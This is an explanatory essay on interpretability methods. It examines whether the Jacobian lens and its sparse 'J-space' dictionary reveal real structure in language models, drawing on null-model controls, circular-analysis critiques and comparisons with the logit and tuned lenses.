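# Do Sparse Dictionaries Built from Output-Directed Vectors Reveal Structure Inside Language Models?

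## Sparse dictionaries built from a model's outputs

Between its input and its output, a large language model represents text as long vectors of numbers, called activations, which people can't read directly. Interpretability research tries to describe these activations in terms people can understand. One method writes each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed set, in which every vector has a label. The set is called a dictionary, and its vectors are called atoms. The description is sparse because each sum uses only a few atoms. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a dictionary whose labels are words or pieces of words. Each atom points in the direction that makes the model more likely to output its word. The researchers argued that the dictionary picks out something like a workspace inside the model, where the model holds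 the concepts it is reasoning with. It is an open question how much of that workspace belongs to the model and how much results from the way the researchers built the dictionary.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model continues with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, as Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), notes. Yet when the researchers applied their readout, the Jacobian lens, to the model's middle layers, "spider" was among the words it returned.

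The effect also appears in an open model. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face site, describes a similar trial on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, then showed body parts such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The logit lens, an older readout, showed filler such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers and "spider" only after layer 26. Both lenses were applied to the same activations from the same prompt, so for several layers, whether "spider" seems to be present depends on which lens is used.

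The Jacobian lens ranks the entire vocabulary for any vector it receives, even a vector of random numbers, so a top-ranked word is not in itself evidence that the lens has detected a thought. The fact that the word was "spider" is evidence, but it is less clear what it shows. A passage about animals that spin webs makes "spider" likely to appear soon, and a tool that detects dispositions to say words might pick up that likelihood whether or not the model uses "spider" to reach "8". The stronger reading is that the model represents the animal as an intermediate step and works out the number of legs from it. Gurnee and colleagues favour this reading, partly because replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changes the answer to "6". Judging any such result requires knowing what these vectors are.

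### Activations, directions and two kinds of dictionary

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position it keeps one vector, called the residual stream, which is usually several thousand numbers long. This vector starts out encoding little more than the identity of the current token. Each layer then reads the vector and adds to it. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier positions, and other blocks process what is already there. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

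At the end of the model, directions correspond to words. For example, the row of $W_U$ for "eight" is the direction that raises the score of "eight". Directions in the middle of the model need not correspond to words in this way. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the residual stream has no built-in coordinate system, each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$.

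Researchers have reason to treat directions in activation space as representing concepts. Single neurons are poor units of description because a concept usually spreads over many of them, and one neuron may take part in several unrelated computations. Directions are better units, since adding the right vector to an activation often strengthens a concept, and removing it weakens the concept. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents more features than the residual stream has dimensions, and that this works because only a few features are active at a time. If the hypothesis is right, an activation is naturally described as a sparse sum of vectors from an overcomplete dictionary, which has more vectors than dimensions.

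With an overcomplete dictionary, the same activation can be written as a sum of dictionary vectors in many ways. Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary holds $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,1)$ and $c=(-1,-1)$. The point $(2,1)$ equals $2a+b$, but because the three vectors add up to zero, it also equals $3a+2b+c$ and infinitely many other sums. Choosing one requires an extra rule, such as preferring the sum with the fewest vectors. What an activation appears to contain therefore depends on the rule as well as on the activation.

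The established way to get a dictionary's atoms is to learn them from a model's activations. Researchers collect many activations from one place in the model and train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild each activation from a few learned features. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and sparsity, and it doesn't use the vocabulary. A person or another model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a description. An SAE can therefore find features that no convenient word describes, including grammatical and bookkeeping features that the model never mentions in its output. Training an SAE takes a lot of computation, and the descriptions are guesses that can be wrong.

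A dictionary built from outputs starts with the labels, so its atoms don't need to be interpreted afterwards. For each token in the vocabulary, the atom is the direction at a given layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token. The calculation ignores how often that direction occurs in real activations and how well the atoms together reconstruct them. Every token gets a vector, even if it corresponds to nothing the model represents in its middle layers. The dictionary has no separate vector for anything the model represents but isn't disposed to put into words.

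Doubts about an SAE feature usually concern whether its label is correct. An output-directed vector's label is fairly reliable, at least in the narrow sense that the vector promotes its word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that, in 18 of 19 open models, adding such a vector halfway through the model made its word the top candidate for 92 to 100 per cent of the words tried. It is less certain that the model uses that direction when no vector is added.

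### The Jacobian lens, step by step

The calculation starts from a single prompt and the residual-stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change to this vector passes through the remaining layers and can change the final vector at position $t$ and, through attention, at every later position. If the change is small enough, the response is proportional to it. The Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, records the proportions. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much coordinate $i$ of the final vector at some position $t'$ moves per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of $h_{\ell,t}$.

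Such a matrix holds for one prompt and one pair of positions, and it mixes two things. In the prompt about web-spinning animals, a push towards "spider" may well raise the score of "8", because the sentence asks for a number of legs. In a text about garden pests the same push would raise other words. Gurnee and colleagues want the general disposition to say "spider" without the particular use that one sentence makes of it, and they try to isolate it by averaging. They average over source positions $t$, over the present and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling the data on which models train:

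$$J_\ell \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This leaves one square matrix per layer. The matrix for layer $\ell$ maps each direction at that layer to the direction it produces, on average, at the end of the model.

Multiplying by the unembedding supplies the words. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token $c$:

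$$v_{\ell,c}^{\mathsf T} \;=\; W_U[c,:]\,J_\ell$$

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study that uses the same construction, calls these vectors atoms and describes each as the token's unembedding row "pulled back to the layer". To read an activation, one sends it through the averaged matrix in place of all the remaining layers and then through the model's own final steps:

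$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) \;=\; \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its unembedding. Apart from that rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation. "Spider" ranks high when the activation's inner product with the "spider" vector is larger than with most other tokens' vectors.

The definition of a derivative does not justify this last step, although the formula is well defined and may be a good approximation. A derivative describes the effect of a small change in an activation from its current value. The readout multiplies the same matrix by the whole activation, as though all of it were a small change from zero. Only experiments can show whether the readouts are informative.

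Some details of the recipe differ from the formula. By default, the lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the next-to-last layer, because Gurnee and colleagues found that including the final block sometimes added noise to the readouts. Their pseudocode also sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If the formula's average weights every pair of positions equally, the sum changes the matrix only by a constant factor (64.5 for passages of 128 tokens), which the rescaling step removes. If the average is instead taken separately for each source position, the sum gives more weight to early positions, because more text follows them. Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants of the recipe and describe their qualitative results as robust to them.

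The averaging itself loses information. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) observes that it compresses every position-to-position Jacobian into a single matrix, although the model's sensitivity differs from one position to another. What survives is whatever points the same way across many contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes this exact with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate channels. Channel $i$ responds to an input direction $x_i$, produces an output direction $u_i$ and has a strength $\sigma_i$. With $w_c$ for the unembedding row of token $c$, each J-lens vector is then a mixture of the input directions:

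$$v_{\ell,c} \;=\; \sum_i \sigma_i\,\langle u_i, w_c\rangle\, x_i$$

A channel contributes a lot to the vector for "spider" if it is strong and its output aligns with the unembedding row for "spider". The channels come from the model's average response to small changes, and words enter only through $w_c$. The paper therefore attributes the underlying geometry to the Jacobian, and says that the unembedding and the sparse decomposition turn that geometry into what looks like a list of concepts. This matters for the spider case because the same geometry could in principle carry different labels.

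The logit lens and the tuned lens differ from the Jacobian lens only in the matrix they use. The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to a middle layer, which is equivalent to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. The tuned lens, like the Jacobian lens, has a separate map for each layer, but its maps are trained to predict the model's final output.

### The J-space as a union of cones

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors form an overcomplete set. According to Gurnee and colleagues, they typically span the whole residual stream. Every activation is then a weighted sum of J-lens vectors, so being such a sum doesn't distinguish one activation from another. The vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the toy case likewise span the plane.

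The authors narrow this down with two conditions. An activation may use at most $k$ vectors, and no weight may be negative. They call the set of activations that meet both conditions the J-space:

$$\mathcal{J}_k \;=\; \bigcup_{|S|=k}\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{c\in S}\alpha_c\,v_{\ell,c}\;:\;\alpha_c\ge 0\Big\}$$

Each choice $S$ of $k$ tokens gives one cone, the set of all sums of non-negative multiples of those tokens' vectors, and the J-space is the union of these cones. For example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and $k=25$, there are nearly $10^{100}$ cones. The authors call the value of $k$ "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it between experiments, usually staying at 25 or below, because they found that about 25 vectors are meaningfully active at a time.

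Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear subspace. A subspace contains all sums and multiples of its members, including negative multiples. With $k=1$ in the toy case, the cones shrink to three rays from the origin through $a$, $b$ and $c$. This set contains $a$ and $b$, but not their sum $(1,1)$ or $-a$. With $k=2$, the three cones cover the entire plane, so the J-space excludes nothing. How much the J-space excludes depends on $k$, the number of dimensions and how the vectors are spread out.

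For an activation outside the set, the J-space component is the nearest point inside it, and the non-J-space part is the remainder. In the toy case with $k=1$, the point $(2,1)$ has the component $(2,0)$ and the remainder $(0,1)$. A real model has $10^{100}$ cones, too many to search, so an algorithm that adds vectors step by step finds an approximate answer. The paper's formal appendix is slightly imprecise here, because its equations use spans and orthogonal projections, which would permit negative weights, while the surrounding text describes cones. The decompositions in the experiments are non-negative.

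Taking the nearest point in a union of cones is not a linear operation. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* notes that the atoms are chosen afresh for each state, so the decomposition depends on the activation. In the toy case, the point $(2,1)$ has the component $(2,0)$, and $(0,2)$ is its own component. The two points add up to $(2,3)$, which has the component $(0,3)$, while their components add up to $(2,2)$. The component of the sum contains no $a$, even though adding the second point did not reduce the amount of $a$. Similar vectors can displace one another in the same way. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) mentions that the directions for different tokens may overlap. An atom for "spider" can then displace the atoms for its plural or for related animals, or be displaced by them, because they account for the same part of an activation.

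The J-space is therefore not a separate compartment of the model. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as "not even a linear subspace, but a sparse subframe". A frame here is a set of vectors that spans a space and contains more vectors than it needs to do so. The term reflects an interpretation by Gurnee and colleagues that depends on superposition, the hypothesis that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. If that hypothesis holds, the J-lens vectors would be the subset of those directions that are associated with tokens. But the calculation yields a vector for every token, whether or not the model has a matching feature, so whether a given vector belongs to the subset has to be established case by case.

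### What the authors claim for it

The hypothesis behind the work comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that Bernard Baars proposed and Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed further. The theory holds that information becomes conscious in humans when it enters a small shared store that many specialised processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues drew from the theory a list of properties to look for in a language model. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and what the dictionary reveals does not depend on the answer.

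Anthropic's central claim is that language models maintain a small, privileged set of internal representations, which the models can report, call up on instruction and reason with, while much more processing goes on outside it. By Anthropic's estimate, the set contains a few dozen concepts at any one moment and makes up under 10 per cent of the model's internal activity. The researchers found the set by searching for representations that are verbalizable, meaning that the model could put them into words if the occasion arose. They then tested whether the same representations had the other properties on their list. Because the lens selects vectors by their effect on words, the researchers acknowledge that a link between the J-space and the model's verbal reports is expected by construction. The method does not guarantee that the model also reasons with these vectors, or that most of its routine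 processing does without them, so those findings can count as discoveries.

The paper says the lens captures the model's underlying structure only approximately and incompletely, and it does not equate the J-space with the workspace. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in text that a model reads) appears as two entries that a human has to combine. At some positions the top words make no sense, and the researchers cannot tell whether the cause is noise, a concept without a one-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise. The paper also concedes that the lens produces a bag of concepts, so a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are connected. When *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space records which concept fills which role, random subspaces of the same size generally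 did at least as well.

These concessions are sensible, but they make the larger claim harder to test. The J-space is a set defined by a formula, while the workspace is a hypothesis about the model. If a concept that should be in the workspace doesn't appear in a readout, one can attribute the failure to the lens without rejecting the hypothesis. A success is also ambiguous if the method might have produced it by itself. To interpret either result, one has to know what each part of the method contributes.

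Labelling an activation in Sonnet 4.5 as "spider" depends on four choices. The first is the projection. Gurnee and colleagues use an averaged Jacobian to carry middle-layer directions to the end of the model, while others use the identity matrix or a trained map. The second is the vocabulary, which fixes the possible labels in advance; "spider" could appear because the tokenizer has a token for it. The third is the sparsity limit, which, together with a ban on negative weights, determines how many atoms can represent an activation and which of several overlapping atoms is chosen. The fourth is which layers to examine. Gurnee and colleagues find usable content between about 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth, and they set those boundaries largely from statistics of the lens itself.

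## What separates a discovered structure from a constructed one

The formula for the J-lens vectors returns a vector for "spider" in any transformer, even an untrained one. Whether a result about these vectors is a discovery therefore depends on what else could have produced it. Some results follow from the definition of the vectors, and others would hold for any dictionary of similar size and shape. Only the rest, which depend on what this particular model learned in training, can support the claim that the model contains a workspace.

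### Three groups of results

Adding the "spider" vector to an activation makes the model more likely to say "spider", and this follows from the definition. Suppose a researcher adds a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the vector $v_c$ for token $c$. On average over contexts, the final residual-stream vector then changes by about $\varepsilon J_\ell v_c$. The unembedding row $w_c$ turns this into a change in the token's score:

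$$w_c^{\mathsf T} J_\ell\,(\varepsilon v_c) \;=\; \varepsilon\, v_c^{\mathsf T} v_c \;=\; \varepsilon\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the score rises. The derivation doesn't depend on training, so it works equally well for a network with random weights. It leaves out the final rescaling and covers only small changes and average contexts, so an experiment with large changes on particular prompts can still fail. Success would show only that the approximation is good.

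With a whole vocabulary of J-lens vectors to choose from, an algorithm can find 25 that add up to a partial fit for almost any target. It could do the same with random vectors, so partly fitting an activation is not specific to J-lens vectors. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtract the fit that an equally large set of random directions achieves.

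The dictionary's construction does not explain why the output changes from "8" to "6" when "ant" replaces "spider", because neither the formula for the "ant" vector nor the size of the dictionary contains information about legs. The model had to learn how many legs an ant has, and its later layers had to connect the swapped direction to that fact.

The same experiment can produce some results that follow from how a vector was defined and others that don't. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. When they added the "lightning" vector while the model was reading the user's message, it reported lightning. This is unsurprising, since the vector promotes the word. But the model didn't say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it was to name the thought. The vector's definition doesn't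 account for this timing, because a vector defined by its average effect on all later positions could have made the word more likely throughout the reply.

### Circular analysis

In *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience* (2009), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned against "double dipping", or using the same data to select something and then to test it. This mistake counts a selection rule as a finding. Suppose a brain scan covers 10,000 small volumes of tissue, none of which responds more to faces than to houses. Noise will make some of them appear to respond more to faces. If a researcher picks the 100 with the largest apparent difference and measures that difference in the same recordings, they will find a large effect that disappears in new recordings.

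Testing on new data solves the problem in the brain scan, but it isn't enough for the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues compute the lens from one set of texts and try it on other prompts, so they don't double dip in the strict sense. But they choose directions for their effect on the model's words, which is also what any later test of influence over the outputs measures. Those directions will have an advantage in such a test, even on new prompts.

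In a response to the Anthropic paper, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise a version of this concern on behalf of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness and moral status in AI systems. The response appears in the same collection as the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues. One of the paper's arguments for a workspace is that J-lens vectors influence an unusually wide range of later computations. They reply that selecting directions for their effects on future words should be expected to yield directions with large internal effects, even if each direction works in its own way. They don't think this makes the main finding trivial, because nobody could have predicted the whole set of effects from the definition.

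### Comparison with a null model

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that did not correct for its thousands of comparisons found "active" regions in the salmon's brain. The salmon served as a null model, a comparison case that lacks the structure under study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) borrows the example and argues that several common methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

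A result is not evidence for the structure if the method also gives it for the null model. If the result disappears for the null model, it depends on something that model lacks, although that may not be the property the researcher had in mind.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

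- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
- the same, except that the model kept its trained unembedding and its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each occurrence of a token a new random input vector so that the model could not recognise words.

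For their main experiments, the researchers trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text, with 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and 32 features active at a time. To measure how well a language model could explain the features, they had Llama 3.1 70B read passages that activated a feature and write a description of that feature. The model then used only the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. They tested 100 features from each SAE.

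In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained one. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model the score curves overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs also often rebuilt the activations of random and trained models with similar accuracy. The gap was wider for small models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

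Heap and colleagues show that a network that has learned nothing can still produce a feature with a plausible description. In a fully randomised model, a feature at layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as covering nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, but the feature was only detecting a token. A random network can preserve this information because multiplying by a matrix doesn't destroy sparse structure. If an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ has only a few non-zero entries, then a random weight matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$. The dictionary changes from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random non-linear layers can make data look sparser than it was, and they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

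They did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. In random models, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. The SAEs had therefore captured something produced by training that did not show up in the usual interpretability score.

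This weakens the argument from readability, which is weaker still for the Jacobian lens because its labels are words from the start. It doesn't show that the lens would give sensible readouts for an untrained network, since the lens doesn't learn its atoms from activations. Gurnee and colleagues' null models instead keep the trained model and change the dictionary, replacing the J-lens vectors with random directions or with a rotated copy of the whole set. Rotation preserves the length of every vector and the angles between them, so a result that disappears under rotation depends on where the vectors point in this model. These controls can show that the directions matter, but testing whether training matters requires an untrained network. An untrained network wouldn't help with the spider experiment, because it has no correct answer for a swap to change.

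### Stability when an arbitrary choice changes

Some choices in building a dictionary, such as the exact value of $k$ or the number of passages to average over, have no right answer. If a finding changes with these choices, it is at least partly a product of them. SAEs are known to have this problem, since two trained on the same data can learn different features.

The number of concepts found in the J-space depends on how they are counted and which words the model reads. Gurnee and colleagues estimated about 25 by counting the J-lens vectors that improve the fit more than random directions would. In their commentary, Dehaene and colleagues suspected that extracting concepts through output tokens had inflated this figure, because several tokens can describe facets of the same object or scene. Later experiments with lists of 80 words supported their suspicion. When the words were unrelated,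 only about six of those the model had already read were among the lens's top 25 at any one comma, counting all the workspace layers together, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet.

The J-space holds 25 items, six, one, or most of an 80-word list, depending on what counts as an item. The contrast between related and unrelated words is more reliable because it doesn't require treating each active vector as a separate concept, and Gurnee and colleagues report that their main findings about the lists hold for cut-offs other than the top 25.

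Stability is weak evidence on its own, because an artefact can be stable too. Heap and colleagues compared SAEs on trained and random versions of a 160-million-parameter model, and the scores barely distinguished the two. That relationship stayed the same when they varied the SAEs' size and sparsity, so a researcher who checked only for stability would have trusted the scores.

### Intervention on something the definition left out

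A J-lens vector is defined only by its effect on one word, so a researcher can change the vector and look for other effects. If only the probability of that word changes, the vector may be just a way to control the output. If the model reaches different conclusions, its later layers must be using the direction, or something that overlaps with it, as information.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with a question and swapped the "Spanish" and "French" vectors at the question's positions. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked for the country's currency before the euro, it answered with the franc instead of the peseta. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages.

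The unchanged continuation is as informative as the changed answers, because a vector that pushed the model towards everything French should have affected its writing too. However, the "French" vector might overlap with the vector for "franc" and so supply part of the currency answer directly. A swap can also put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Passing this test shows that a direction can control a conclusion, but showing that the model normally reaches the conclusion that way requires further control experiments.

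### Agreement with a measurement that doesn't use the dictionary

The philosopher William Wimsatt made robustness central to his account of what is real. In "Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination" (1981), he called a thing robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. If the methods have unrelated sources of error, it would be a coincidence for those errors to all produce the same result. Wimsatt also warned that methods may appear independent while sharing an assumption. For example, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens both use the unembedding matrix, so when both detect "spider", a distortion from that matrix could be affecting both results.

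Mental arithmetic provides a better example. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" and tracked the intermediate results through the layers. In the lens readout, 21 rose to first place at about 71 per cent of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. They then used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with values from other runs to test how the answer changes. For each step, the depths that mattered matched those in the lens readout. Since patching doesn't need a dictionary of words, the order of the steps is unlikely to be a product of the lens.

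Disagreement would have been harder to interpret. The lens might have invented a pattern, or patching might have missed one that was there.

### Real patterns from a chosen angle

A result can depend on both the model and the researcher's choices, so these tests don't sort results neatly into discovered and constructed. A cylinder casts a rectangular shadow when lit from the side and a round one when lit from above. The shadow depends on where the lamp is placed, but it also depends on the object, since a cone lit from the side would cast a triangular shadow. Similarly, the averaged Jacobian is a researcher's choice, and another projection would have shown something else, but what this one shows can still depend on the model.

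Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind in "Real Patterns" (1991). He held that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every element, even if the description contains some errors. His main illustration was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some groups of cells, called gliders, appear to travel across the grid. An observer can predict the grid's future cell by cell, or make the same prediction with far less work by treating the cells as a glider moving down and to the right. Dennett allowed that the same data can contain several patterns, and that two observers may reasonably prefer different ones.

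By this standard, the J-space describes activations poorly, because it leaves out most of what they contain, but it describes the model's behaviour much better. For example, the short description "the model is treating the animal as a spider" predicts both the answer "8" and the change to "6". The case for a real pattern therefore rests mainly on predicting behaviour and hardly at all on reconstructing activations.

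### A realist and a sceptical reading

A realist can point out that Gurnee and colleagues selected the vectors for their effects on words, but found that they also carry unspoken steps of reasoning and respond to instructions about what to hold in mind. The effects are also selective, since a vector that controls the model's answer about a passage's language has no influence on the language in which the model continues the passage. Dehaene and colleagues stress that neither the initial architecture nor the training explicitly promotes a division between a workspace and everything else, and they think the division appears because flexible planning requires it. On this reading, the best explanation for these properties occurring together is that the model has a common format for concepts in use, and that the lens reveals part of it.

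The sceptic accepts most of these results but disputes the explanation. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to keep its intermediate results in the residual stream. Many of those results will influence later text, so a search for directions that promote words should find some of them. The method then divides what it finds into single words and limits how many can appear in one decomposition, which makes the contents look like a short list of separate thoughts. If each direction is useful independently of the others, the J-space is a collection of useful directions, and calling it a workspace implies a unity that nobody has observed.

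The Spanish passage is hard for the sceptic to explain, because selecting directions for their influence on words doesn't explain why a vector should affect answers about a language without affecting the writing. The realist's argument is weakest in its last step, which infers a single structure from a collection of representations with similar properties. The Eleos researchers separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they consider the evidence for it strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest is that the stream has the features of a global workspace described in neuroscientific theory, including specialised modules that all receive the same information.

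Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and also contributed to the collection, doesn't expect models to think in terms of J-lens vectors. He asks instead why the lens matches the model's own representations well enough to be useful, which doesn't require an exact match. His example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the name, the model retrieves several facts, including basketball and Chicago, before the text shows which one it will need. In some texts the model will go on to output "basketball", so the direction that stores the concept will also tend to promote the word, and averaging over many texts picks up that tendency.

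How well the lens vectors match the model's own representations seems to vary. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts in four categories, the swaps worked most reliably for countries, whose vectors were strongly present in the activations beforehand, and poorly for number words, whose vectors were only weakly present. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace or represent them in directions that don't line up with the vectors for number words. Deciding between these explanations would require finding the model's representation of small numbers without starting from the lens.

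## How the choice of projection decides what can be found

If the lens vector for a number word does not align with the direction in which the model stores that number, the projection may be the cause. The projection is the map from a middle-layer activation to the end of the model. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens can each return a different word for the same activation, so the choice of lens partly determines what a researcher can find.

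### Forecasting a word and promoting a word

The logit lens uses the identity as its map, so it works only where the model already stores concepts in the coordinates of the unembedding. The tuned lens predicts which word the model usually goes on to produce when it has a given activation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, shows which words would become more likely if the activation moved slightly in some direction while everything else stayed the same.

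Suppose a prompt is a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, and the activation already represents Mars. The best prediction of the output is "red", which the later layers will work out from "Mars". A small push along the Mars direction, averaged over many texts, mostly promotes "Mars" itself, since few texts contain a question about the planet's colour. In his commentary, Nanda similarly argues that a trained map picks up whatever later layers tend to compute, whereas a tiny push is too small to trigger that further processing. On this one prompt, though, even a tiny push may promote "red", so much of the difference between the two methods must come from the averaging.

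Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt with the unspoken step "Mars" and the answer "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58 per cent of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the depth onwards. On other prompts, the tuned lens did list the unspoken step, but below guesses at the output. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage in predicting the output came from a constant it adds to every activation.

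All three lenses share a final rescaling step, which also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, according to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026). The direction that determines the rank of token $c$ is therefore $J_\ell^{\mathsf T}\Gamma^{\mathsf T}w_c$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, while the J-lens vector is $J_\ell^{\mathsf T}w_c$. The ranked lists and the sparse decompositions thus use slightly different vectors for the same word, unless the gains are equal or the software has already multiplied them into the unembedding.

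### Tests with known intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues picked the Mars prompt and five others to illustrate how the other lenses fail, so it can't show how often they fail. To measure that, they assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the word it is about to say. The sets cover multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with an order of operations, poetry and typos. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* includes a later collection modelled on these sets. In that collection, a Spanish prompt asking for the opposite of "grande" should make the model compute the English word "small" before giving the Spanish answer. The misspelling "resturant" should produce "restaurant", and when the first line of a couplet ends in "fog", the model should compute "dog" as a rhyme.

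For each prompt, the researchers applied the lens at one token position chosen in advance. They defined pass@$k$ as the fraction of concepts that appeared among the lens's top $k$ words at any layer. They then scored each lens by the area under the curve of pass@$k$ against the logarithm of $k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-hop questions and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. The next token in those two sets is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token well should return that.

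To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the activation along each lens's vector for the intermediate concept. They measured the change in the output using KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. On the multi-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction caused roughly twice the divergence of removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction, and swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer more often. This advantage may come partly from selecting J-lens directions for their effect on outputs, but the output that changed here was the colour, not the word "Mars".

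The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because, they argue, the directions that best predict the output aren't the ones that best reveal the computation behind it. This also limits what can be concluded from *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an independent test by a self-described beginner. In that test, the J-lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, which is more surprising for a lens that averages over future effects. However, the lens came from only 30 passages, later 150, and the test didn't involve any unspoken concepts. The author also points out that the logit lens works unusually well on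 GPT-2.

One mishap in that project shows how prediction scores can mislead. After the author deleted all but the largest 1 per cent of the matrix's entries, the J-lens began to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. It did so by returning commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different top words across 60 prompts. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well on next-token prediction without revealing anything about the activation. Returning common tokens is much less likely to succeed on a test where the correct answer is "Mars".

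### What the test sets leave out

Gurnee and colleagues chose test concepts that are all single-token words. Every correct answer therefore has its own J-lens vector, so the tests can't reveal misses caused by the lens lacking a label. They also can't measure whether a method finds something with no name, such as a marker for which of two people the sentence is about. Researchers who use such tests to choose a method will tend to choose one that is good at finding nameable nouns and adjectives, and may then conclude that the model's internal concepts are nameable nouns and adjectives.

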